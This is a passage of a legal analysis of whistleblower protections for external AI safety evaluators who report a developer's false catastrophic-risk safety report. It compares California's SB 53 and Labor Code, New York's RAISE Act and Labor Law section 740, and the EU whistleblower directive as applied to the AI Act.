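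Nobody has established who asked for the change. Wiener told the Public Press that he could not recall the details, and his office declined to name the people involved. The Senate Rules Committee released letters sent to other committees but no direct communications with Wiener or his staff.

The reasons are better documented. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, told the Public Press that developers worried about their trade secrets and did not want whistleblowers to draw them into public or private disputes. He argued that if too many people could claim protection, many more would use it unfairly against the companies. Gandhi wanted to balance those worries with protecting the public.

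Three business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, argued instead that California already protected employees who reported violations of law, and that this set a clear standard. Because researchers can disagree about what is dangerous, they said, a right to report "danger" would invite reports about ordinary experiments.

The Signals Network, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers, replied that the broadest possible coverage best protects both whistleblowers and the people the technology affects. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, which had supported an early draft because its protections were broad, said the Legislature had narrowed those protections to certain people in certain parts of a company. Luskin names external auditors and consultants among the well-qualified people the law leaves out. The critics can also point to New York's general whistleblower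 statute and federal laws for aviation, which cover contractors.

SB 53 addresses much of the legitimate concern about trade secrets by limiting who can receive protected reports. A covered employee has no protection if she gives a secret to a competitor or a newspaper, and Luskin notes that the Attorney General may not publish information in the office's reports that would compromise a developer's trade secrets. LawAI finds that the law imposes no general duty of confidentiality on the authorities that receive reports, which leaves some risk of a leak. The Legislature could have added such a duty and still covered contractors.

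Gandhi's point about numbers applies more to contractors in general than to evaluators. Public Press reporters found that contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry, so covering all of them might well have produced many more claims. But very few contractors test models for catastrophic risks. The March draft already limited coverage to those who did that kind of work, and the September amendments removed them all. The business groups' objection to vague dangers would not have applied to a rule that let contractors report only violations of law.

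### Reporting a developer while working for someone else

The Berkeley tester can still rely on section 1102.5. It forbids an employer to retaliate against an employee for telling a government agency about something she has reasonable cause to believe violates state or federal law, even if the violator is not her employer.

In the leading case, *McVeigh v. Recology San Francisco*, a recycling company dismissed Brian McVeigh, a supervisor, after he told the police that fellow employees were recording inflated weights for customers' bottles and cans, which made the company pay out too much. The company argued that section 1102.5 protected only reports about an employer's own wrongdoing, and cited a preamble in which the Legislature spoke of employees who believe "their employer" is breaking the law. Siggins (2013), writing for the state's Court of Appeal, rejected the argument. He held that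 the section covers reports of unlawful activity by third parties such as contractors and employees, relying on an earlier decision that had protected a worker who reported her employer's contractor. He added that an employer may have a financial motive to suppress reports that reflect badly on it even when others committed the wrongdoing.

That reasoning fits an evaluation nonprofit, which depends on the developer for access to models and so has a reason to keep an employee quiet even when it has done nothing wrong itself.

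Another Court of Appeal decision, *Cardenas v. Fanaian*, involved a report even less connected to the employer's own affairs. According to the law firm Proskauer, a dental hygienist told the police that she suspected a coworker of stealing her wedding ring, and her employer dismissed her. The court let her claim go ahead even though her report did not implicate the employer.

These cases do not quite settle the matter, because a developer is neither the nonprofit's contractor nor the tester's coworker. In 2022, a federal appeals court considered a relationship closer to that between tester and developer. Justia's summary describes a consultant to the US Army Reserve who believed he had to prepare an environmental assessment in a way that broke federal law. He told the client and his supervisor at SpecPro, his employer, and SpecPro dismissed him. According to LexBlog, the appeals court found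 that the lower court had misapplied California law when it held that his reports to the client's project leader were unprotected. The case supports a consultant's claim against his own employer over a client's project. Because the client was part of the government, the case does not show that complaining to a private developer about its own conduct is a protected disclosure.

Section 1102.5 also protects a disclosure whether or not making it is part of the employee's duties, so a tester does not lose protection just because finding dangers is her job. Siggins applied this rule to McVeigh's claim under the section. However, he accepted a stricter rule under a separate California law on false claims for government money, where an employee hired to detect fraud must make clear that she is doing more than her job.

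The Berkeley tester does need to report a violation. Siggins distinguished McVeigh's case from one in which a school principal passed complaints about two teachers to her superiors and the court treated this as an internal personnel matter. A court might similarly find that a routine test report listing a model's abilities doesn't report a violation. The tester should therefore state in writing that the developer's public statement is false and that she believes this breaks the law.

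### The false safety report as a violation

A dangerous capability is not illegal in itself, and LawAI observes that SB 53 does not require companies to tell the state about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The tester can instead report the false statement, because SB 53 prohibits large frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models. A developer seems to clearly violate this rule if it claims that tests found no expert-level help with biological weapons when it holds results that show such help.

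The developer could argue that the September amendments protect it, because they exempted statements made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. If it published the report before the nonprofit sent its results, it may say that it believed the statement when it made it, and that refusing to correct a statement is not the same as making one. This is a decent argument about the developer's own liability, but it would not necessarily defeat the tester's claim, because she needs only reasonable cause to believe a violation occurred. Ettinger (2025), in *Employee bringing a whistleblower retaliation claim under Labor Code section 1102.5(b)*, reports a December 2025 decision in which an employee had wrongly accused his employer of breaking the Equal Pay Act. The Court of Appeal held that his belief only had to be reasonable, not legally correct.

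The tester may also be able to report other violations. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe its risk assessments when it releases a model, including whether it used third parties and whether the model reached any of its risk thresholds. If the developer leaves the nonprofit's tests out of that description, the tester could report the omission. She could also report a developer's failure to follow its published safety framework.

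All of this assumes that SB 53 applies to the developer. In January 2026, LawAI could identify only two frontier developers from public information, xAI and OpenAI, and only OpenAI as a large frontier developer. That list is probably out of date, but testers may have the same difficulty identifying covered developers, because coverage depends on how much computing power went into developing a model, which developers often keep secret. A tester who reasonably believes that the developer is over the threshold should still qualify under the test in section 1102.5.

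She could report the violation to the Attorney General or another agency. Section 1102.5 would protect her testimony at a hearing held by the Legislature. A foreign regulator might count as "a government agency", but the section does not define the term. The section would not protect her if she went to a journalist.

The nonprofit could not lawfully dismiss her for a protected report. If it did, she could bring the same kind of statutory claim as McVeigh and a common-law claim that her dismissal violated public policy. Luskin thinks the common-law claim gives AI employees significant rights outside SB 53. But she needs an employment contract under California law, so a tester employed by an evaluator in London could not use the section merely because the developer was in San Francisco.

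The case is harder if the developer retaliates and the nonprofit then has no work for the evaluator. Borkenheim, in *Courts Clarify California Whistleblower Law*, reports a ruling that an employee does not count as the winner of her case if the employer would have dismissed her regardless of her whistleblowing. The nonprofit would say it dismissed her because it lost a contract. She would answer that it lost the contract because of her report, so it cannot show that it would have dismissed her without one. Her answer seems to fit the wording of the test better, but accepting it would make a small nonprofit pay for what the developer did.

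### The trade secret exclusion

Section 1102.5 has an exclusion that could remove much of this protection. The section does not apply to an employer's action against an employee who violates the confidentiality of trade secret information, or to policies that implement that confidentiality. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Whistleblower Complaint* page states that state law does not protect a private-sector whistleblower whose disclosure reveals a trade secret.

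The text does not limit the exclusion to the employer's own trade secrets, so the nonprofit could argue that it dismissed the tester for revealing the developer's. Whether safety test results are trade secrets is open to dispute. The developer might argue that a rival could learn from them what its unreleased model can do. A judge might well be reluctant to treat proof of the developer's own false statement as a trade secret, but the tester would bear the risk of losing on that point.

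She can reduce the risk by reporting less. She could tell the Attorney General which sentence in the safety report is false, that she has seen results that contradict it, and that the nonprofit holds those results. The Attorney General could then demand them from the nonprofit, whose agreement may well allow it to answer a legal demand. Her report would be weaker, though, because the Attorney General would have less reason to act quickly on one sentence about unseen tests.

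Covered employees are better off on this point because section 1107.1 contains no trade secret exclusion of its own. An outside tester who takes a weapons result to the Attorney General may lose her protection if a judge considers the result a trade secret, but an Anthropic or OpenAI employee's right to report it there does not depend on that ruling.

### Can the developer count as an employer?

Section 1102.5 restrains the tester's employer, which is usually not the developer. In 2015 the Legislature broadened the term "employer" to include some companies that use workers supplied by others. Ebbink (2015), who analysed the bill for the Assembly, reported that its supporters wanted to fill gaps by covering "client employers" and "controlling employers", and that no one had registered opposition.

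A client employer is a business that gets workers from a labour contractor to do work within its usual course of business. CaseMine's text of the definition excludes businesses with five or fewer supplied workers at any one time. METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI each have six members, and a large developer probably has many other agency workers, so this threshold is unlikely to be the obstacle. The definition of "worker" is more of a problem because it excludes executive, administrative and professional employees who are exempt from overtime pay, which probably describes most AI researchers. An evaluation organisation would also say that it carries out its own assessments and does not supply labour.

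The work must also take place at the client's premises or worksite. Embedded evaluators may meet that condition, but the Berkeley tester, who uses a model from her own office, probably does not. The list of employers in section 1102.5 is not exhaustive, so a lawyer could argue on other grounds that the section covers the developer. On these facts, though, the tester should assume that California law does not stop the developer from cutting off the nonprofit's access.

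### When a freelancer is legally an employee

The freelance biologist has no employer to dismiss her, and according to Borkenheim, the California Supreme Court has confirmed that the Labor Code's whistleblower protections cover only employees. But she may legally be an employee even if her contract calls her an independent contractor.

California presumes that a person who provides services for pay is an employee. Under Public.Law's *Labor Code section 2775* text, the company that hired her can rebut the presumption only by proving all three parts of what lawyers call the ABC test:

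- A: she is free from the company's control and direction in doing the work.
- B: the work is outside the usual course of the company's business.
- C: she customarily works in an independently established trade or business of the same nature.

The test applies for the purposes of the whole Labor Code, which includes both whistleblower provisions.

The developer has to prove all three parts. It could probably prove part A if the biologist chooses her own hours and methods. Part B would be harder. Frontier developers test their own models, employ people to do it and must publish accounts of their risk assessments, so probing a model for dangerous knowledge looks like part of their usual business. Part C depends on her career. Someone who runs a consultancy that tests AI models may satisfy it, while a university researcher who does a few hours of testing a year probably does not.

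The main exemption covers contracts between genuine businesses. FindLaw lists its twelve conditions, all of which the company must prove. Among other things, the biologist must have a written contract that states her pay, keep a separate place of business, advertise her services to the public, be able to negotiate her rates, and be free to do similar work for other clients without restrictions. If the company fails to prove one of the conditions, the ABC test applies, as the California Labor and Workforce Development Agency's *B2B Requirement Chart* (2025) confirms.

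A pathogen expert recruited by a developer may never have advertised as a model tester. A fixed fee would count against the exemption, and so would a term barring her from testing rivals' models. Even if the developer met all twelve conditions, a court would still decide whether she was a contractor by applying the older, more flexible test from the 1989 case *Borello*.

Participants in prize programmes are less clearly covered. OpenAI's $50,000 offer for a universal way around its biological safeguards pays only for a successful result, so a participant who finds nothing may have trouble showing that she provided services for pay.

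If the biologist is legally an employee, her employer is the developer and her work is assessing the risk of critical safety incidents, so she is a covered employee. She could then report the capability as well as the false statement, and the developer could not lawfully use her confidentiality agreement to prevent a report to the Attorney General. She could also ask a court to stop the developer from ending her contract in retaliation. She would be better protected than the Berkeley tester, who has a secure job but is not employed by the developer.

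The developer would point out that the Legislature deliberately removed contractors from SB 53. The tester would reply that she was never legally a contractor. Section 2775 preserves exceptions that other provisions expressly make to the word "employee", but deleting a mention of contractors from a bill is not an express exception. LawAI mentions a narrower version of this argument, for contractors who work full-time for one company under long contracts. The ABC test does not require full-time work, so a part-time tester can make the argument too.

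The biologist has to decide whether to call the Attorney General before any court has ruled on whether she counts as an employee. If she calls and a court later rules that she doesn't, she will have broken an agreement she signed herself, with no protection under either statute.

### The federal challenge to state AI laws

SB 53 may not last in its present form. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order intended to prevent a "patchwork" of state regulation. The Public Press reports that the order directs the US attorney general to sue to overturn state AI laws and threatens to withhold internet funding from states that do not comply. An order to sue does not itself suspend a state law, which stays in force unless Congress overrides it or a court strikes it down.

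Section 1102.5 is less exposed to legal challenge because it is a general employment law that does not single out AI. But the Berkeley tester needs a violation to report, and without SB 53 she would lose the most obvious one. She would have to argue that the false safety report broke some other law, such as a general ban on deceptive business practices. If she reported while SB 53 was in force, she would probably keep her protection even if a court later struck down SB 53, because that protection would depend on what she had reasonable cause to believe when she reported.

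## New York: the RAISE Act and Labor Law section 740

New York's frontier AI law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, contains no whistleblower protection. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. A tester in New York who reports a developer must rely on section 740 of the state's Labor Law, a general statute that applies to any employer with at least one employee. Although section 740 suits the employed tester rather badly, it suits the freelance biologist well, because it covers some independent contractors and lets them report dangers that break no law.

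### How the bill lost its whistleblower section

Assembly member Alex Bores introduced the bill in March 2025. Section 1422 of his draft, the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), would have let employees tell the developer or the attorney general about a substantial risk of "critical harm", even if the developer was complying with the law. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. "Employee" included contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers who assessed such risks. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) followed three weeks later with the same section.

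This draft suited outside evaluators unusually well because it bound contractors as well as developers, and it defined a contractor as any person or legal entity that assessed critical risks on the developer's behalf. A developer could not have punished an evaluation organisation for reporting it, and the organisation could not have dismissed an employee for reporting the developer. The draft also barred developers and contractors from preventing a disclosure, so they probably could not have used a confidentiality agreement to block one. A nonprofit that takes no money from developers and chooses its own tests might have had to argue that it worked on a developer's behalf in order to be covered.

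The Legislature removed the section before it passed the bill in June 2025, along with a requirement for annual third-party audits. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025) reports the explanation from Bores's office, which believed the Labor Law already covered "most (if not all) of the conduct" in the deleted section. This is largely right about conduct, since section 740 lets people report smaller dangers, and to more authorities, than the deleted section would have. But the deleted section would also have protected organisations, and employees who reported a developer they did not work for.

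The version of the RAISE Act that Hochul signed on December 19, 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), has no whistleblower section. On March 27, 2026, she signed an amendment that replaced almost the whole Act with text modelled on SB 53. The Legislature had dropped the whistleblower protections nine months before this amendment, although *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley, attributes their loss to it.

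The amendment removed a ban on deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Under that ban, a tester could have reported the planned release of such a model as a violation in itself.

The final text of the RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, does not mention section 740. However, a clause in the act preserves rights and remedies under existing law, so section 740 applies to AI developers as it does to hospitals or building firms.

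### When a freelancer counts as an employee

In 2021 New York widened the group of workers that section 740 protects, as Nixon Peabody's *New York expands protections for whistleblowers* (2021) explains. The current definition, in the New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*, includes people who work for pay under an employer's control and direction, and former employees. It also includes independent contractors who are "natural persons" (individuals rather than companies), if a business has "employed" them for work that furthers its enterprise and they "are not themselves employers".

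If the freelance biologist lives in New York and contracts with the developer in her own name, she seems to meet this definition. She doesn't have to prove that she is really an employee, as she would in California. When large frontier developers deploy a new model, the RAISE Act requires them to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and of how far third-party evaluators were involved. Work that feeds into a document the developer must publish to sell its product furthers its business, so the developer would have a weak argument that her testing is only a check on that business.

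Section 740 protects a freelance evaluator only if she is a natural person and not herself an employer. It defines an employer as anyone who employs one or more employees, and its definition of employee includes freelancers. A biologist who pays a graduate student to check her results might therefore be an employer and lose her protection. Signing through her own company is also risky, because a company is not a natural person. She could argue that she did the work herself, but the developer would reply that it had engaged only the company.

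Participants in prize programmes face a similar difficulty, because someone who attacks a model hoping to win $50,000 may not be "employed" by the developer in any sense.

### Dangers as well as violations

Section 740 protects an employee who discloses an activity, policy or practice of her employer that she reasonably believes either violates a law, rule or regulation or "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". It does not have SB 53's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. LawAI reads New York's law as covering significant harm to even one person.

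The biologist could therefore report the dangerous capability itself. The developer might object that an unreleased model endangers nobody, or that its safeguards will block questions about weapons. These objections would carry some weight if the developer had postponed the release or shown her that the safeguards worked. They carry much less while the developer is telling the public that the capability does not exist, because users and regulators would then have no reason to ask about safeguards. She needs only to reasonably believe that the danger exists, and test results showing expert-level help with a biological weapon should support that belief.

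From January 1, 2027, she could also report the false safety report as a violation of the RAISE Act, which forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. If the developer published its report before that date, it could argue that the Act did not yet apply. She might then rely on SB 53, which is already in force, because section 740 defines "law" to include any state statute, not only New York's. It is uncertain whether a court would accept another state's statute here, but her claim would not depend on it.

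Cooley notes that the White House is urging Congress to override state AI laws. An override would weaken the biologist's protection less than a California tester's, because she could still report the danger under section 740 if Congress overrode the RAISE Act.

Section 740 applies whether or not the disclosure falls within the employee's job duties, so the developer cannot argue that she was merely doing the testing it paid for. The section also has no trade-secret exclusion like the one in California's section 1102.5.

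### The duty to tell the employer first

Before going to a public body, an employee must make a good-faith effort to notify a supervisor and give the employer a reasonable opportunity to correct the problem. A supervisor is someone in the employer's organisation who can direct the employee's work or has managerial authority to take corrective action. A message to the contractor-support desk might not count. The biologist in the example asked for a correction and was refused, so she has met the requirement if she asked a supervisor. She should keep a copy of the request.

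She can skip this step in five situations:

- There is an imminent and serious danger to public health or safety.
- She reasonably believes that telling the supervisor would lead to the destruction of evidence or other concealment.
- The activity could reasonably be expected to endanger the welfare of a minor.
- She reasonably believes that telling the supervisor would result in physical harm to her or someone else.
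- She reasonably believes that the supervisor already knows and will not correct the problem.

The exception for imminent danger may be the hardest to use, even when the danger is a biological weapon, because it requires that the danger actually exist. The exceptions for concealment and for a supervisor who already knows require only a reasonable belief. The evaluator has good grounds to fear concealment if the developer has already published a false safety report.

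Section 740 also protects a threat to disclose. The biologist can tell the developer that she will go to the attorney general unless it corrects the report, and the developer may not punish her for the warning.

### Who may receive the report

The list of public bodies includes Congress, state legislatures and elected local bodies, along with their members and staff. It also includes courts, prosecutors, police, and federal, state and local agencies. The biologist could go to the attorney general, a state senator or a congressional aide, even if no hearing or investigation is under way. She would have no protection if she went to a journalist, and probably none if she went to a foreign regulator, because the agencies on the list are federal, state or local.

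Taken literally, the list would protect her if she sent weapons-related test results to a town councillor, but an office that can handle them would be a better choice. On November 17, 2026, Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large frontier developer for a first false statement and up to $3 million for each later one.

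The Department of Financial Services also has a new AI office, which will receive safety reports under the Act. The office is still small. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, covered its first full-time appointment in September. The office must set up a way for members of the public to report critical safety incidents. It may review these reports, but it must review those from developers. The Act exempts incident reports from the state's freedom of information law. However, a capability found in testing is not a critical safety incident if it has hurt nobody, so a tester who reports only a capability could not count on that exemption. Before sending the details, she should ask how the office will keep them secret.

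### Remedies, and the confidentiality agreement

If the developer retaliates, the biologist has two years to sue and can have a jury trial. A court can order the developer to stop retaliating, restore her position, and pay her lost earnings and legal costs. It can also impose a civil penalty of up to $10,000, and punitive damages if the violation was wilful, malicious or wanton. Someone who tests models a few hours a year may lose little in earnings, so punitive damages probably matter more to a large developer.

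The developer has a defence if it acted on grounds other than her report, such as a budget cut or the end of a project, and section 740 does not require it to prove this by clear and convincing evidence. A court may also order her to pay the developer's legal fees if it finds that her case had no basis in law or fact.

The definition of retaliation is broad enough to include cancelling an evaluator's contract. It also covers actions that would harm a former employee's current or future employment, which might include warning other developers not to hire her.

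Section 740 contains no rule about confidentiality agreements. The biologist could argue that a lawsuit for breach of contract "penalizes" her for a protected report and is therefore retaliation. The wording allows that reading, but the listed examples concern dismissals, damage to later job prospects and threats to contact immigration authorities. Even if she is right, she has a claim against the developer for suing her but not immunity from its suit, so she might have to defend herself first and recover her costs later.

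### The employed tester and her organisation

Suppose the Berkeley nonprofit and its tester are in New York instead. If the developer cuts off the nonprofit's access, the nonprofit has no claim under section 740, because the section protects only individuals. The tester has no obvious claim against the developer either, since she neither works for it nor contracts with it.

A tester working in a developer's offices might argue that she is under the developer's control and direction. But evaluation organisations promise that their staff set their own questions and reach their own conclusions, and her argument weakens to the extent that they keep that promise.

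She is plainly an employee of the nonprofit, but section 740 protects disclosures about an activity, policy or practice "of the employer", and the dangerous model and the false report are the developer's. California's courts have read section 1102.5, which has no such phrase, to cover reports about other people's wrongdoing. New York's wording makes that reading much harder to support. The same limit applies to people who give information to a public investigation, so she might lack protection even for answering the attorney general's questions about the developer.

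Her best reply is that the nonprofit has its own practice of keeping quiet about a public statement it knows is false, to preserve its access. She would have to show that she reasonably believed this silence was unlawful or posed a specific danger to the public. That would be difficult in the example, because the nonprofit had at least asked for a correction. She would have a better case if the nonprofit had let the developer cite its tests in support of the false report, or had told her to sign a summary that left out the biological results. Section 740 also protects an employee who refuses to take part in such a practice.

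The deleted section of the RAISE Act would have avoided this problem, because it covered reports about "the large developer's activities" and bound the developer's contractors.

### Testers who work in another state

Section 740 does not specify where an employee must live or work. It allows a lawsuit in the county where the retaliation occurred, where the employee lives, or where the employer has its principal place of business. A freelance biologist in Ohio who worked for a developer based in Manhattan could cite the last option as evidence that the Legislature did not mean to exclude her. That evidence is weak, because the provision only governs where a suit may be filed.

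A biologist who lives and tests models in New York for a San Francisco developer is in a stronger position, because she did the work and suffered the loss in the state. The developer might still argue that it made the decision in California, or point to a clause in her contract choosing California law. If that clause governed her claim, she would have to prove that she was legally an employee.

The RAISE Act applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York, which probably includes every widely used frontier model. That scope determines which models the developer's duties cover, but it does not extend section 740 to everyone who tests them. The original Berkeley tester has no New York employer or workplace. She could send her findings to New York's attorney general, but if the nonprofit fired her for it, she would almost certainly have to sue under California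 law.

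## The European Union: the whistleblower directive applied to the AI Act

A tester who works in the European Union can report a developer that does not employ her, and she has a defence if the developer sues her for it. The EU's whistleblower directive, adopted in 2019, covers freelancers, the staff of outside organisations and, to some extent, the organisations themselves. Since August 2, 2026, it has applied to breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. But it protects a tester only if she reports a breach of law, not just a danger, and it probably does not protect someone who works in California under a US contract.

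### How the AI Act came under the directive

Article 87 of the AI Act, a single sentence, applies Directive 2019/1937 to the reporting of infringements of the Act and to the protection of people who report them (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 87*). According to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026), before August 2 these people could rely mainly on confidentiality, unless their report also concerned a subject the directive already covered, such as product safety or privacy. But the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports insiders at AI companies, argued in *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) that the AI Act fell under the directive from the start because it is itself a product safety law.

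The July 2026 amendments known as the "digital omnibus" did not change Article 87. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postpones the main duties on high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but it amends no article between Articles 77 and 95 and sets no new date for Article 87. It also does not defer the duties on general-purpose AI models, as the law firm Steptoe confirms in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* (2026).

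National law is a bigger source of doubt. A directive instructs member states to pass laws, and a whistleblower who sues a private company normally has to rely on those laws. In a guide for people considering a report, Koivula and Koch found that every member state had adopted such a law by July 2025. But the European Commission had not yet confirmed that the laws complied with the directive, and in 2024 it had found that several needed improvement, including in what people could report and how the laws protected whistleblowers. Member states also still had to incorporate the AI Act into these laws. Ireland, for example, had not designated an authority to receive reports about AI.

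In a country that has not yet updated its whistleblower law, a developer could argue that the law does not mention the AI Act. The tester would answer that Article 87 is part of a regulation, which applies in every member state without national legislation, and that national courts must interpret their own law in line with EU law as far as they can. Her argument is good, but she could not count on it, because Article 87 has applied for only four months and a contested retaliation case usually takes much longer to reach a final judgment.

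### Whom the directive protects

*Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) protects people who learn of a breach in a work-related context. Article 4 covers, at a minimum, workers, the self-employed, volunteers, trainees, shareholders, managers, and anyone working under the supervision and direction of contractors, subcontractors and suppliers. It also covers former workers and people who learned of a breach while negotiating for work they never started.

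A freelance biologist in the EU therefore does not have to prove that she is really an employee, as she would in California. She also stays protected if she hires an assistant or works through her own company, either of which might disqualify her under New York's section 740.

An employed tester qualifies as a worker, and the directive lets her report someone other than her employer. It defines information on breaches to include breaches in "another organisation with which the reporting person is or was in contact" through her work. New York's section 740 has no equivalent. Her coverage under the directive also doesn't depend on whether the evaluation organisation takes money from the developer or chooses its own tests.

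Participants in prize programmes are harder to classify under the directive. A security researcher who enters OpenAI's $50,000 biology challenge as part of her business is self-employed. Someone who enters as a hobby would have to argue that her participation was a work activity in which she could suffer retaliation, because the directive defines a work-related context that way.

Article 4 extends the directive's protective measures to legal entities that the whistleblower owns, works for or is otherwise connected with through work. But only a natural person can be a "reporting person". If an evaluator's board sends a report in the organisation's name alone, the developer might argue that the organisation is unprotected because there is no whistleblower. An employee who knows the facts should also sign the report.

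The whistleblower needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information was true when she reported it and that it fell within the directive's scope. She keeps her protection even if an investigation later finds no breach. Member states must penalise people who knowingly report false information.

### Which breach a tester could report

The directive covers acts that are unlawful under the EU laws within its scope, or that defeat the purpose of those laws. Unlike New York's section 740, it does not cover dangers that involve no breach of law, and a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon does not by itself breach the AI Act. Member states may go further, and some have. France's Sapin II law, as amended in 2022, protects people who report a threat to the public interest, so a tester in Paris might be protected for reporting the capability itself.

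The AI Act also has no direct equivalent of SB 53's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk, so the tester has to look for a duty that the developer broke by hiding the result.

The relevant duties fall on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. Article 53 applies to nearly all of these providers. Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) includes biological incidents among the risks that their providers must address. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. The Act also binds US developers, because a company that places a model on the EU market must comply wherever it is established, according to the text in Osborne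 Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

| Duty | What the developer must do | How concealment could breach it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Article 53) | Record the model's testing and evaluation results, and give the record to the authorities on request | It leaves the tester's results out of the record |
| Information for companies that build on the model (Article 53) | Tell them enough to understand the model's capabilities and limitations | It tells them that the model lacks the ability |
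| Evaluation (Article 55) | Test the model, including by attacking it, to identify and mitigate systemic risks | It disregards a test that identified such a risk |
| Mitigation (Article 55) | Assess and mitigate systemic risks | It releases the model without dealing with the danger |
| Incident reporting (Article 55) | Report serious incidents to the authorities | Probably no breach while nobody has been harmed |

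If the developer releases the model without safeguards against helping with weapons, the failure to mitigate is the obvious breach. The case is harder if the developer has quietly added good safeguards and lied only about why they were needed. The tester knows what the developer told the public, but she would then have to rely on its documentation, which she has probably never seen.

If a company publicly denies a finding, the tester can infer that the company has probably left it out of its records too. This inference is fairly strong but not certain, because companies sometimes write different things for different readers, as Anthropic did in the public and private versions of its August risk report. But the tester does not need to have seen the records, because the directive covers "reasonable suspicions", including suspicions about attempts to conceal a breach.

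The evaluator could also look outside the AI Act. The directive also covers consumer protection, and a false safety claim that misleads people who pay for the model may break consumer law. This second ground would be useful in a country whose whistleblower law does not yet mention the AI Act.

### Models the developer has not released

In the worked example, the developer has not yet released the model. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model reaches the market, according to the text published by the Emerging Technology Observatory. The developer could therefore argue that there is nothing to report yet.

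The directive deals with much of this problem because it covers potential breaches that are "very likely to occur". As evidence of this, a tester could point to a planned European release date, the published safety report and the developer's refusal to correct it. Her position is weaker if the developer has not decided whether to release the model, and weaker still if it plans to use the model only internally. Koivula and Koch consider it unclear whether the directive covers risks that arise solely from internal use. This is a serious gap because a stolen or misused internal model could still help someone build a weapon.

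### The Code of Practice

The Commission published a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models in July 2025. The code is voluntary, but developers that follow it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, called the code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

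Signatories agree to carry out a full assessment of systemic risks before they place a model on the market. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, they must also send a report that includes any external evaluations to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. This helps a tester considerably, because a signatory that leaves her organisation's results out of the report has hidden them from the regulator as well as from the public. Breaking a voluntary code is not automatically a breach of the Act, but the developer would struggle to show that it had assessed the risk properly.

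According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the Code's signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, unless they have shown that a model is as safe as an earlier one or cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts. The evaluators must follow strict security and confidentiality protocols. A developer might cite those protocols against an evaluator who goes to the authorities, but the Code's preamble, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, preserves all obligations under the whistleblower directive.

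Two of the Code's measures mention retaliation. Measure 8.3 asks signatories to promote a healthy risk culture. One of its examples is not retaliating against a person who gives the authorities information about systemic risks, if she acquired the information through work for the company and has reasonable grounds to believe it. This goes beyond the directive because it covers risks as well as breaches. But it is only an example of what a healthy culture might include, and a nonprofit that takes no payment may not be working "for" the company.

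Measure 3.5, which covers monitoring after a model's release, is firmer. Signatories give independent evaluators free access for this monitoring and promise not to retaliate against them, legally or technically, for testing the model or publishing their findings. Technical retaliation would presumably include shutting an evaluator out. The evaluators must meet conditions, such as following the company's disclosure procedure, which normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days. These commitments do not help a tester who finds a danger before release, when it could still be prevented.

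Even the independent experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter thought whistleblowers needed more protection. They recommended that the AI Office open its own reporting channel and give people who used it the same rights as those who reported to national authorities.

### Reporting to the AI Office

The AI Office opened that channel in November 2025 for people with a professional connection to a company that provides general-purpose models or certain AI systems. Pingen lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among those who can use it, and the AI Whistleblower Initiative adds suppliers. An employed tester whose organisation has an agreement with the developer seems to qualify, because she learned of the problem through professional contact with the company.

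She can report anonymously, in any official EU language, and attach documents. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* describes a secure inbox through which she can follow her report's progress and answer questions without giving her name. According to Pingen, the office confirms receipt within seven working days and states within fourteen whether it is competent to handle the case. Within three months, or six in exceptional cases, it reports back on what it has done.

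Only three staff members receive the reports, and they need the whistleblower's consent to share identifying information, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative. The initiative found the framework promising but could not verify that the protections work in practice. It also had a stake in the assessment, because it had advised the AI Office on the channel's policies.

An external evaluator who reports anonymously may still be identifiable. An organisation such as METR lets few of its staff see a non-public model's output. If the AI Office confronts the developer with a particular test result, the developer may be able to narrow the source to a handful of people. The directive covers a person who reports anonymously and is later identified, but by then she may already have lost her job.

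The AI Office's channel accepts a wider range of reports than the directive protects. When the channel opened, the office invited information about any activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health or public trust. A tester who reports only a dangerous capability may have her report considered carefully but get no protection from retaliation. Her report should therefore name the AI Act duty that she believes the developer has broken or is about to break.

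Members of the public have a separate complaints tool, but they must identify themselves to use it, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* page. A tester who used it by mistake would lose her anonymity.

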